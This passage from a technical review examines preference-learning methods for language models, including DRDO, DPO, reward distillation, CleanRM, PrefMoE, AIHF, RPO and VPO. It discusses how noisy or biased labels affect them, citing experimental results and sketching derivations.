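Using the teacher as the judge favours DRDO, because DRDO trains its student to reproduce the teacher's score differences, which the other methods had no access to. If the teacher scored some style too highly, the student could learn that style and win because of it. The same objection applies to another test, in which the teacher scored DRDO's news summaries above the starting model's.

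Some of the baselines also look weak. With the two largest OPT models, DRDO beat e-DPO almost as often as it beat the starting model, which suggests e-DPO training had hardly raised the scores the teacher gave. With Phi-3-Mini, DRDO beat DPO more often than it beat the starting model, as if DPO had made the policy worse. But in a separate test on 40 UltraFeedback prompts, with the OPT teacher as judge, DPO beat the Phi-3-Mini starting model on 31 prompts and DRDO beat it on 33.

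The e-DPO baseline used three reward models that differed only in the random starting weights of their reward heads, whereas Fisch and colleagues varied the length bias in their main ensemble. Because the three models were trained on the same pairs, they are likely to share mistakes. They were also trained without the language-modelling term that Nath and colleagues used to improve DRDO's teacher, so part of DRDO's lead may come from a better teacher rather than from how it trains the student.

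AlpacaEval is a fairer test of the policies trained on UltraFeedback. It contains 805 instructions, and the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had no part in training the student. DRDO won 62.03% of its comparisons with e-DPO and 61.61% of those with DPO, each with a margin of error of about 3.4 points. These results are the paper's best evidence that DRDO is generally better at following instructions, although the doubts about the e-DPO baseline still apply.

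### Removing parts of the loss

Nath and colleagues tested the parts of DRDO on 40 news articles using Phi-3-Mini, and GPT-4o scored each summary from 0 to 1. The table shows Wilson intervals, which suit small samples better than the usual margin of error.

| Opponent of full DRDO | DRDO's wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DRDO without the reward term | 34 of 40 (85%) | 71–93% |
| DRDO without the preference term | 36 of 40 (90%) | 77–96% |
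| DRDO with the DPO loss in place of the reward term | 32 of 40 (80%) | 65–90% |
| IPO | 26 of 40 (65%) | 50–78% |

The 85% result is the most informative because it shows that removing the reward term made the summaries noticeably worse. The loss alone doesn't show how much that term affects the student's writing through the shared layers. The drop in quality doesn't show that the student had learned which pairs were close, since a second training task can also help by stabilizing those layers.

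DRDO's 90% win rate over the version without the preference term is unsurprising, because no other term in the loss trains the student's text directly. Nath and colleagues conclude that the reward term contributed slightly more than the preference term, but their figures suggest the opposite, since the version without the preference term lost two more comparisons than the version without the reward term. They accept that the sample is too small for this difference to be significant.

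The comparison with IPO was much closer, with both methods averaging a score of 0.21. DRDO won more often, but by a smaller average margin (0.09, compared with 0.16 for IPO). IPO wasn't in the main experiments, so only this small test compares the two.

There is similarly little published data on how to set $\gamma$, which controls how quickly DRDO's updates fade as the policy learns a label. In the 40-prompt UltraFeedback test, DRDO beat the starting model on 30 prompts at $\gamma = 1$, 33 at $\gamma = 2$ and 24 at $\gamma = 5$. These results are evidence against $\gamma = 5$, but the difference between 1 and 2 is too small to show which is better.

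Nath and colleagues did not deliberately flip labels in any experiment or compare DRDO with conservative or robust DPO, so their results provide no direct evidence of how wrong labels affect DRDO or whether it does better than a simple correction to the DPO loss. A limited search found no peer reviews of the paper, independent replications or later work that uses DRDO as a baseline, though some may exist.

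### An experiment that would isolate the effect

An easy first step would be to repeat the TL;DR experiment with confidence measured as distance from 5. Ratings of 4 to 6 would mark doubtful pairs, and ratings of 1, 2, 8 and 9 would mark clear ones. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* adjusted for differences in how labelers use such scales. For each labeler, the researchers found the confidence level above which they expected the labeler to agree with them 80% of the time. A new split could use the same kind of adjustment.

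Confidence would still be an imperfect guide, because, as *ResponseRank* warns, indirect signs of preference strength such as response times and annotator agreement are often noisy and confounded. A stronger experiment would collect about 20 votes on each of several thousand pairs, then select pairs with near-even votes and pairs with a clear majority, matched for edit distance, length and topic. The training file would contain one randomly drawn vote per pair, as ordinary datasets do. Researchers would vary the share of near-even pairs, perhaps from 10% to 90%, while keeping the number of pairs and training passes constant.

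Comparing DRDO, DPO and reward distillation would require several training runs of each, with the same teacher for DRDO and reward distillation. DPO trained without the near-even pairs would be another useful baseline. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but including them still made a reward model more accurate.

The most revealing control would be a version of DRDO that shuffles the sizes of the teacher's margins between pairs. Each pair would keep the teacher's choice of winner, and the average margin would stay the same, but the student would lose the information about which pairs are close. If this version did as well as ordinary DRDO, the method's advantage would have to come from something other than that information.

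People, or a model with no role in training, should judge the results. If DRDO handles near-even pairs especially well, its lead over DPO should grow as those pairs make up more of the training data, and shuffling the margins should remove that growth. An 80% chance of detecting a 4-point change in a win rate near 79%, at the 5% significance level, would require about 1,600 test prompts for each training set. Variation between training runs would raise that number.

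## When a reward model is a better teacher than the labels

Distillation helps with noisy data only if the reward model's scores are more accurate than the labels it learned from. That can happen because the reward model fits every pair with one set of parameters, so its scores for one pair also depend on the labels of similar pairs. Independent errors in those labels tend to cancel, but the reward model learns any error that the labels share.

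### What averaging removes

Suppose a dataset contains 100 pairs like the near-even pair, each with one label, and the reward model can't tell the pairs apart. In every pair, 55% of people prefer the first summary, which is the shorter one. In one version of the dataset, random flips reverse 20% of the labels. In another, 20% of the people who prefer the shorter summary mark the longer one instead, perhaps because it looks more thorough. The table shows how often a majority of the labels would correctly favour the shorter summary. The last two rows repeat the calculation for pairs like the clear pair.

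| Pairs and errors | Labels for the shorter summary | Right order from 100 labels | Right order from 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-even, random flips | 53% | 69% | over 99.99% |
| Near-even, shared length bias | 44% | 10% | under 0.01% |
| Clear, random flips | 74% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Clear, shared length bias | 72% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

More labels make the right order more certain when the errors are random flips, but when the errors come from a shared bias, more labels increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong order on near-even pairs. Clear pairs keep the right order under both kinds of error because the majority is large enough to outweigh the errors.

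Averaging restores the order of the clear pairs but not their margin. Random flips keep the margin at 1.05 instead of 2.20, however many pairs there are. Averaging also does not remove stable disagreement between groups, because the reward model learns only the overall split.

Even a coarse average can measure the strength of a preference more accurately than a single label. With clean labels on the earlier equal mix of near-even and clear pairs, a reward model that can't distinguish the two kinds estimates a 72.5% preference for both, an error of 17.5 percentage points on each. A single label gives an estimate of either 0% or 100%, with a root-mean-square error of about 50 points on the near-even pairs and 30 on the clear ones.

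In Fisch and colleagues' length experiment, the bias came from the choice of pairs, so the training sets still contained correctly labelled examples that contradicted the pattern. When the annotators themselves favour length, many such examples have the wrong label, so the experiment does not show that a teacher can overcome a shared bias.

Testing on held-out labels won't reveal such a bias if the same kind of annotator produced them. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) used HH-RLHF to train reward models based on ten language models. None reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74 from the text alone (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Adding four features, including response length and a toxicity score, raised the best result to 0.84. But if annotators favour long responses, length helps to predict their labels whether or not it makes a response better. The higher score therefore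 doesn't show that the model with the added features would be a better teacher.

### Explicit and implicit rewards

Like a reward model, a DPO policy shares parameters between pairs, so it also averages labels. A separate reward model is worth training as a teacher only if it generalises better than the policy's implicit reward.

Early evidence came from *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024). On new pairs from the training dataset, explicit reward models beat implicit ones in 52% of comparisons, close to a tie. On other datasets they won over 90% of the time, and the implicit reward's accuracy fell by 3% on average. Lin and colleagues also used each kind of reward to label new responses for two further rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit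 reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained both kinds from the same six language models (1 to 8 billion parameters), using the same data and loss. The table shows how often each kind ranked test pairs correctly. RewardMATH is a set of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems.

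| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | new pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | the same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | new pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

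The explicit reward was more robust to changes in wording, but the implicit one did better when trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues' unfamiliar datasets were mostly chat, questions and summaries, which may be why they saw no such reversal.

DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward model differ in how a gradient update on one response affects the scores of others. Suppose "Yes" beats "No" in training, and the test pair is "Sure" against "Never". If the layers below the output stay frozen, DPO changes only the weights of "Yes" and "No". The margin between "Sure" and "Never" stays at zero, so the implicit reward ranks them no better than chance. An explicit reward model scores its internal representation of the whole response, so if "Sure" has a representation close to that of "Yes", its score rises too. Razin and colleagues prove this result for one-word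 responses.

The implicit reward can be even less reliable for longer responses, because raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others that would fit in its place. A paraphrase of a preferred response can therefore lose reward. In a test with statements of agreement and disagreement, both kinds of model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still always right, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time. All parameters were trainable in this test, so the effect doesn't depend on frozen layers.

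A rival explanation is that a policy has to learn to write good responses, which can be harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward. Yet the policy that defined the implicit reward never generated a valid route, so an accurate implicit reward does not guarantee a good policy.

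These results refine the averaging argument. An explicit reward model can pool evidence from pairs with similar meanings, while DPO depends more on shared wording. But a distilled student is still a language model, and the squared distillation loss changes its margins through the same token probabilities as DPO, with updates that differ only in size and sign. The student therefore benefits from the teacher's better generalisation mainly on the pairs the teacher scores, which is a reason to have the teacher score many unlabelled pairs, including paraphrases.

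A reward model's accuracy on held-out labels doesn't show whether it is more accurate than the labels, because that also depends on how many labels are wrong. Suppose every pair has a right answer and random flips affect the same share of labels in training and testing. If 20% of the labels are flipped, a reward model that agrees with 75.2% of them must be right 92% of the time, compared with 80% for the labels. With only 5% flipped, the same model would be right 78% of the time and the labels 95%. The two are equally accurate at a flip rate of about 14.5% for the explicit models in the first row of the table and 23% for the implicit ones. These thresholds are only illustrative, since UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, whose errors are unlikely to be purely random.

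They also apply to pairs outside the teacher's training data. DRDO requires the teacher to score the same pairs it was trained on, so a teacher that has memorised its training labels reproduces the flipped ones. Developers could reduce this risk by splitting the data and having each teacher score the part it wasn't trained on.

### When two-stage training beats DPO

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with the two-stage method, which fits a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy against it. The paper first assumes unlimited preference data that follow Bradley–Terry, and judges each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. In this setting, both methods find the best policy if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the best behaviour.

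The methods differ when one of the models is too limited. With an accurate reward model and a limited policy, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better. It learns the reward exactly, then finds the best policy available. DPO finds the limited policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labels, and that policy may not have the highest reward. With a limited reward model and a flexible policy, DPO has the advantage because the two-stage method loses information in the first stage.

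If both models are limited in exactly the same way, the two methods perform equally well. In that case, online DPO, which collects preferences on responses from the current policy, can outperform both. For other combinations of limited models, either method can do better.

Shi and colleagues tested these cases with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) on safety data, comparing the two-stage method with online DPO. They used an existing reward model as the ground truth. They limited a policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and a reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer. The results matched the theory, but experiments on such small models can't show which limitation dominates in current systems.

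The two-stage method may have another advantage when data is limited. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose the first word before the rest exists. Choosing well requires estimating how good the response will be if the reference policy continues from that word. A reward that depends on only a few features can therefore require a policy that depends on many.

Shi and colleagues prove this for a task with two-token responses. Let $d$ be the number of features, $k$ the number that matter to the first token's reward, and $n$ the number of preference pairs. The squared errors in the estimated margins scale as

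$$\text{reward model: } \frac{k\log d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}$$

They cite an earlier finding that 4.2% to 7.5% of features can be enough for an effective reward model. With 4,096 features, the reward model's advantage under the formulas is then only a factor of 1.6 to 2.9, ignoring constants. The first formula also assumes an estimator that limits the number of features it uses, which takes a lot of computation. For an estimator that needs less computation, the proven error shrinks only with the square root of $n$. The lower limit on DPO's error holds once $n$ is roughly $d^2$ or more, and in that range the guarantee for this second estimator is no better than DPO's. The proof therefore doesn't show that ordinary reward-model training has the full advantage.

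Shi and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model and a DPO policy on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. As the data shrank, the reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, for both general quality and safety.

Distillation can also provide this benefit, which comes from the reward model. But the guarantee for limited policies requires the second stage to maximise reward, so it doesn't apply to distillation. Fisch and colleagues' proof that distillation finds the best policy assumes that the policy is unrestricted.

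### What changes when labels are wrong

None of the experiments just described flipped labels on purpose. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) analyses wrong labels mathematically. The analysis assumes either a reward that is a weighted sum of known features or a policy whose log probabilities have the same form, up to normalisation. Under these assumptions, both the two-stage method and DPO reduce to logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. Wrong labels then create the same estimation problem for both methods, so a reward model has no built-in advantage.

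For random flips, Zhou and colleagues also improve on Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee for robust DPO. Their bound on lost reward shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs instead of the fourth root, so halving it takes four times as many pairs rather than 16.

The analysis also covers cases where developers flip some labels on purpose to protect annotators' privacy and an adversary changes others. The order of these two steps matters. Suppose privacy protection flips 20% of the labels, and an adversary then moves the observed preference by 5 percentage points. Correcting for the known flips means dividing by $1 - 2 \times 0.2$, which turns the 5 points into 8.3. If the adversary acts first, the flips shrink the change to 3 points and the correction restores it to 5. The same arithmetic applies to honest annotators with a shared bias, so correcting for random flips can enlarge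 a systematic error.

The next table collects the conditions under which the theory favours each method.

| Situation | Favoured method |
|---|---|
| Unlimited data, and both models flexible enough | neither |
| Accurate reward model, limited policy | two-stage |
| Limited reward model, flexible policy | DPO |
| Both limited in the same way | neither, but online DPO can beat both |
| Few pairs, and a reward that depends on few features | two-stage |
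| Wrong labels, with linear models on the same features | neither, at the estimation step |

### Correcting the teacher with a few trusted labels

A small set of trusted labels can reveal errors that averaging leaves in place. CleanRM, which Pan and colleagues designed for feedback on single responses, uses such a set to estimate two error rates for each response. One, $\mu$, is the chance that a good response gets a bad label, and the other, $\nu$, is the chance that a bad response gets a good label. If $y$ is 1 for a recorded good label and 0 for a bad one, the corrected label is

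$$\hat y = \frac{y - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}$$

With $\mu = 0.3$ and $\nu = 0.1$, a good label becomes 1.5 and a bad one becomes −0.17. Neither is a possible preference, but they average to the correct value. A truly good response gets a good label 70% of the time, so its average is $0.7 \times 1.5 - 0.3 \times 0.17 \approx 1$. The average for a truly bad response is 0.

CleanRM estimates the error rates by comparing the corrected labels with the trusted ones. It uses optimal transport, a method that finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total distance between matched examples. Two examples are farther apart if their labels differ or if a language model represents their responses differently. Training adjusts the error rates until the total distance is small. The reward model then trains on a corrected loss like that of robust DPO, but with separate error rates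 for each response.

Because the two rates can vary with the response, this approach could in principle correct a length bias by learning that long responses often get undeserved good labels and short ones undeserved bad labels. This only works if the people who supply the trusted labels don't share the bias.

Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three datasets, keeping 5% of the training labels clean and flipping labels among the rest. They measured $R^2$, the share of variation in the clean test labels that the model explains. A negative value means the model predicts worse than always guessing the average.

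| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef, the best competing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| Full CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating the rates separately for each response accounts for between about 46% (on HelpSteer) and 75% (on PKU-SafeRLHF) of the gain over no correction. Pan and colleagues also used the safety reward models to train two policies with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Compared with the uncorrected reward model, CleanRM raised the safety score on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, from 0.665 to 0.794 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.522 to 0.696 for Llama-3.1-8B.

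The experiment simulated annotator mistakes by flipping labels, with probabilities set by a reward model trained on the clean labels. These simulated mistakes may be easier to predict from the text than real ones. The main comparison also lacks a model trained on the clean 5% alone, which would show how much the noisy labels contributed. Pan and colleagues leave preference pairs to future work.

### Several reward experts for conflicting annotators

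Trusted labels help less when annotators want different things, because someone has to decide whose preferences count as correct. PrefMoE, from Yuan and colleagues, addresses such conflicts with four reward experts on top of shared layers. For each recorded movement of a simulated robot, a small network called a router weights the experts, and the reward is the weighted average of their scores. A penalty discourages the router from relying on one expert.

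Yuan and colleagues trained policies in simulation on rewards learned from human comparisons. Up to 100 annotators supplied labels for the walking and maze tasks, and 10 for the manipulation tasks. The filter in the table, an adapted method called RIME-offline, excludes or temporarily reverses suspicious labels, but it scores each moment of a movement separately.

| Tasks | Filter for suspicious labels | One expert | Four experts |
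|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (normalised score) | 67.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Mazes (normalised score) | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Manipulating objects (success rate) | 62.5% | 73.4% | 74.6% |

The advantage of four experts on the walking tasks was negligible with 10 annotators and grew as the number approached 100, which supports the explanation that experts help when annotators differ. The experts also reduced the damage from random errors. With an extra 30% of labels flipped, the four-expert version kept 88% of its walking score and the one-expert version kept 74%. On one of the two mazes, the one-expert model is described as better in the paper's text, but the table shows four experts ahead by 65.1 to 60.4.

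However, the router's input includes the robot's movement but not who the annotator is. PrefMoE therefore gives each movement the same reward for every annotator, and can't represent both preferences when two people disagree about a pair. On the near-even pair, a similar model for text would have to give one margin for the 11 people who prefer the first summary and the 9 who prefer the second. The experts may help because they let the reward rule vary between kinds of movement. They also add parameters, so a single expert of the same total size would be a useful control.

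Neither paper combines its reward model with policy distillation. Pan and colleagues used GRPO, and Yuan and colleagues used implicit Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method for fixed datasets. Both reward models produce a single score, so either could supply a distillation target. CleanRM's scores would need care because its labels describe single responses. Suppose 80% of people would like one response and 60% would like another, and their reactions to the two are independent. The difference in log odds is 0.98, which is also the log odds that someone who likes exactly one of the two likes the first. But a person who likes both can still prefer one, so these differences would need checking against real comparisons before training a policy to match them.

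## Other ways to learn the reward and the policy at once

Nath and colleagues freeze DRDO's teacher before they train the policy, so the policy's outputs cannot change how the teacher scores responses. In a stricter sense, a method learns the reward and the policy at once only if the reward guides the policy and the policy also affects which reward the method learns.

Optimisation researchers write joint learning of the reward and the policy as a bilevel problem. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) puts the reward's parameters in an outer problem and the policy's parameters in an inner one. The inner problem is to find the best policy for each candidate reward, and the outer problem is to choose among the rewards. If the outer objective measures only how well a reward predicts a fixed set of labels, the policy does not affect the choice.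 One can then solve the outer problem first, which is the ordinary two-stage method. DPO is also not joint learning in the strict sense, because it fits its implicit reward to the labels alone, even though the reward and the policy are the same network.

### Judging the reward on the policy's own responses

The policy can influence the reward by supplying the responses that people compare. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a change in the reward then changes both the policy and the data used to judge the reward.

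*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) works through a case close to SAIL, a method from 2024. The outer problem looks for the reward with the lowest preference loss on responses drawn from that reward's own best policy. Substituting the closed-form best policy, as in the derivation of DPO, turns the two levels into one. If $\ell$ is the DPO loss on a pair, averaged over people's preferences, the gradient for a sampled pair is

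$$\nabla \ell + \ell\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

The first part is the usual DPO gradient. The second accounts for the policy's influence on its own data, and it makes responses less likely when they appear in pairs with an above-average loss. Even with the correct margins, the average loss is 0.69 on the near-even pair and 0.33 on the clear one, so the second part makes the policy less likely to produce responses that divide people, however good both are. A flipped label on the clear pair raises its loss from 0.11 to 2.30, which also makes both of its responses less likely.

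### One reward for demonstrations and preferences

Ordinary RLHF uses demonstrations, which are example answers to imitate, for supervised fine-tuning and uses preference pairs for the reward model. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, fit one reward to both. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), maximises

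$$w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy for the reward $r_\theta$ under the usual KL penalty. A good reward must therefore predict the labels and also have a best policy that would write the demonstrations. With $w_1 = 0$, the problem splits into the two stages of RLHF.

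Problems of this kind often require second derivatives, but here the gradient is simple. Up to a factor that $w_1$ can absorb, the gradient of the demonstration term is the average of $\nabla r_\theta$ over demonstrations minus its average over the policy's own responses. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Improve the policy against the current reward, for example with PPO.
2. Draw a demonstration, a response from the new policy, and a preference pair.
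3. Raise the reward of the demonstration and the winner, and lower the reward of the policy's response and the loser.

The policy is never quite optimal for the current reward, so its samples only approximate those of the optimal policy. Li and colleagues prove that over $K$ rounds, with a reward step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, the average distance between the policy and the best policy for the current reward shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$, and so does the average squared gradient. The method therefore approaches a stationary point, which need not be the best reward.

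Li and colleagues also solve a small case exactly. With two possible responses and $\beta = 1$, AIHF adds up the demonstrations and votes for each response, and the policy gives each response a probability equal to its share of the total. The two-stage method multiplies the odds from the demonstrations by the odds from the votes. The table applies both rules to the example pairs, assuming that 20 people wrote demonstrations and chose between the two summaries in proportion to the population's preferences.

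| Votes in the data | Share for the first summary, two-stage | Share for the first summary, AIHF |
|---|---|---|
| Near-even pair, one vote for the first | 100% | 57% |
| Near-even pair, one vote for the second | 0% | 52% |
| Near-even pair, all 20 votes | 60% | 55% |
| Clear pair, one vote for the first | 100% | 90% |
| Clear pair, one vote for the second | 0% | 86% |
| Clear pair, all 20 votes | 99% | 90% |

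In this setting AIHF separates the near-even pair from the clear one, which DRDO's loss can't do with a single label, and reversing the label moves the policy by only 5 percentage points. All of the extra information comes from the demonstrations. Twenty people wouldn't write the same two summaries word for word, so in practice the benefit depends on how well the reward model generalises from demonstrations to similar responses. People's writing may also differ from their preferences, since someone who writes short summaries may prefer to read detailed ones.

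AIHF weights evidence by its quantity. If the clear pair has 100 accurate demonstrations and 1,000 votes, 20% of them flipped, the policy's share is 75%, barely better than the 74% that the votes alone would give. Counting each demonstration ten times would raise it to 82%, but a developer would need to know that the demonstrations deserve the extra weight.

The learned margin also depends on $\beta$. In the exact solution, Li and colleagues divide both the policy's rewards and the preference margins by $\beta$, but in the training algorithm they divide only the policy's rewards. At $\beta = 0.1$, with an initial policy that favours neither summary, the margin that best fits the votes on the near-even pair is then 0.20, while the one that best fits the demonstrations is 0.02. If the initial policy already matches the demonstrations, they pull the margin towards zero. This may be one reason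 why AIHF stayed closer to its starting model than RLHF did in the experiments.

AIHF's advantage in those experiments is clearest on small models. Li and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues, using 10,000 demonstrations, and scored its responses with a separate reward model. Direct AIHF, a variant without a reward model, combines the DPO loss with a supervised loss on the demonstrations.

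| Method | Score with 5,000 pairs | Score with 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| IPO | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Direct AIHF | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

AIHF's lead over RLHF was larger with fewer preference pairs, as expected if the demonstrations make up for missing preferences. In a test on film reviews with 1,000 pairs and 1,000 demonstrations, the scores AIHF's reward model gave to its own policy's text had nearly the same distribution as the true scores, while the match for RLHF's reward model was poor. This is direct evidence for learning the reward and the policy together, because a reward model has to be accurate on what the policy currently writes.

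The advantage nearly vanished at 7 billion parameters. Averaged over six benchmarks, AIHF scored 64.8%, Direct AIHF 64.3% and DPO 63.2%. Direct AIHF's score rose from 63.5% to 64.3% as Li and colleagues cut the weight on demonstrations from 0.01 to 0.0001. But a weight of zero gives DPO, so differences of about a point may have little to do with the demonstrations. AIHF's reward model scored 72.6% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 71.2% for one trained on preferences alone. Almost all of the gain came from reasoning questions.

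These experiments vary the amount and quality of the data but not the share of wrong labels. In the robot tasks, for example, the preference pairs come from mediocre policies, but the labels still favour the better behaviour. The experiments therefore don't test AIHF's tolerance of flipped labels, which is inferred from the pooling formula.

### A max–min objective that becomes DPO plus imitation

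The policy can also affect the choice of reward without supplying any new responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, look for a policy that does well under an unfavourable reward. Fisch and colleagues' pessimistic objective drew that reward from a set of plausible models. Here, any reward in a broad class is allowed, but one that fits the labels badly pays a penalty:

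$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + \mathcal{L}_R(r)\Big\}$$

The response $y$ comes from the policy and $y_0$ from a fixed baseline distribution. The last term is the Bradley–Terry loss on the labels, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the pessimism. If the policy moves to a response that the data provide little information about, the minimisation can lower that response's reward while barely worsening the fit.

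The objective reduces to a simple loss, though it looks hard to train. The first step is to swap the maximum and the minimum. This swap fails for Fisch and colleagues' finite set of reward models, but Liu and colleagues assume conditions that make it valid. It is enough for the class of rewards to be compact and convex, which roughly means that it contains every weighted average of its members.

For a fixed reward, the best policy $\pi_r$ is then the usual reweighted reference policy, and its reward minus the KL penalty averages $\beta \log Z_r(x)$, where $Z_r$ is the partition function. This leaves a minimisation over rewards alone:

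$$\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-r(x,y_0) + \beta\log Z_r(x)\big] + \mathcal{L}_R(r)\Big\}$$

Next, write the reward in terms of its best policy, as in the derivation of DPO. The partition function cancels, and the reference policy's contribution is a constant. Replacing $\pi_r$ with the policy in training gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

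This is DPO plus supervised fine-tuning on the baseline responses. Liu and colleagues use the recorded winning responses as the baseline and call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO), which is different from NVIDIA's reward-aware method with the same initials. Direct AIHF has the same form but uses separate demonstrations instead of the winning responses.

The added term fixes one of DPO's two problems with single labels. In an example from Liu and colleagues with one label, the loss is lowest only when the winner has a probability of 1, which rules out the degenerate policies described earlier. The overconfidence remains, because minimizing the loss on a single label from either example pair still requires a probability of 100% for the recorded winner. If the label is flipped, the imitation term directly trains the policy to write the response that people like less.

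Repeated votes would moderate the imitation term. With all 20 votes on the near-even pair, that term alone is lowest when the policy gives the more popular response a 55% share, while DPO alone is lowest at 88% when $\beta = 0.1$. Liu and colleagues chose $\eta = 0.005$, which under their formula lowers the optimum only from 88.1% for DPO alone to 87.4% for the two terms combined.

The guarantee is that, with suitable settings, the policy's shortfall in true reward against any chosen rival policy shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ pairs. The data need to cover only the responses that the rival and the baseline produce, a much weaker condition than the full coverage in Fisch and colleagues' Theorem 1. The proof assumes labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, so it allows for sincere minority votes on near-even pairs but not for flipped labels. The bound also contains the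 factor $(1+e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 100 for $R = 2.20$ and 10,000 for $R = 4.60$.

Because the theorem measures only reward, it favours near-deterministic policies. It sets $\beta = 1/\sqrt{N}$, which is about 0.004 for 60,000 pairs. If the reward were learned perfectly, a policy with this $\beta$ would almost always produce the majority's choice, even on the near-even pair.

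When two 7-billion-parameter models were trained with the new method, the probability of the winners stayed notably higher than under DPO, as the derivation predicts. The gains in quality were small. GPT-4 preferred the new method's responses to DPO's in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other, with 150 usable comparisons each and a margin of error of about 8 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate after correcting for length rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the first model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the second. Liu and colleagues write that the imitation term reduces the side effects of uncertain labels, but they didn't vary the number of wrong labels in these comparisons.

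### Value-incentivised preference optimisation

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, reached nearly the same loss independently. Their method, VPO, fits the reward to the labels but adds a bonus or penalty for the reward's value $J^*(r)$, which is the highest KL-penalised reward that any policy could earn under it:

$$\min_r\;\big\{\ell(r) \mp \alpha J^*(r)\big\}$$

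Here $\ell$ is the Bradley–Terry loss summed over the pairs. Online training, which collects new preferences, uses the minus sign and so favours rewards under which the value is high. Offline training uses the plus sign and so disfavours them.

The value has to be pinned down first, because adding 5 to every reward raises $J^*$ by 5 without changing the fit to the labels. Cen and colleagues require the average reward to be zero over a fixed calibration distribution $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. For the best policy $\pi_r$, the quantity $r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so its average over $\pi_r$ equals its average over $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. The reward averages to zero there, which leaves

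$$J^*(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

Substituting this and again writing the loss on the labels in terms of the policy gives the DPO loss plus one term. This term raises the probability of responses from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ in the offline setting and lowers it in the online setting.

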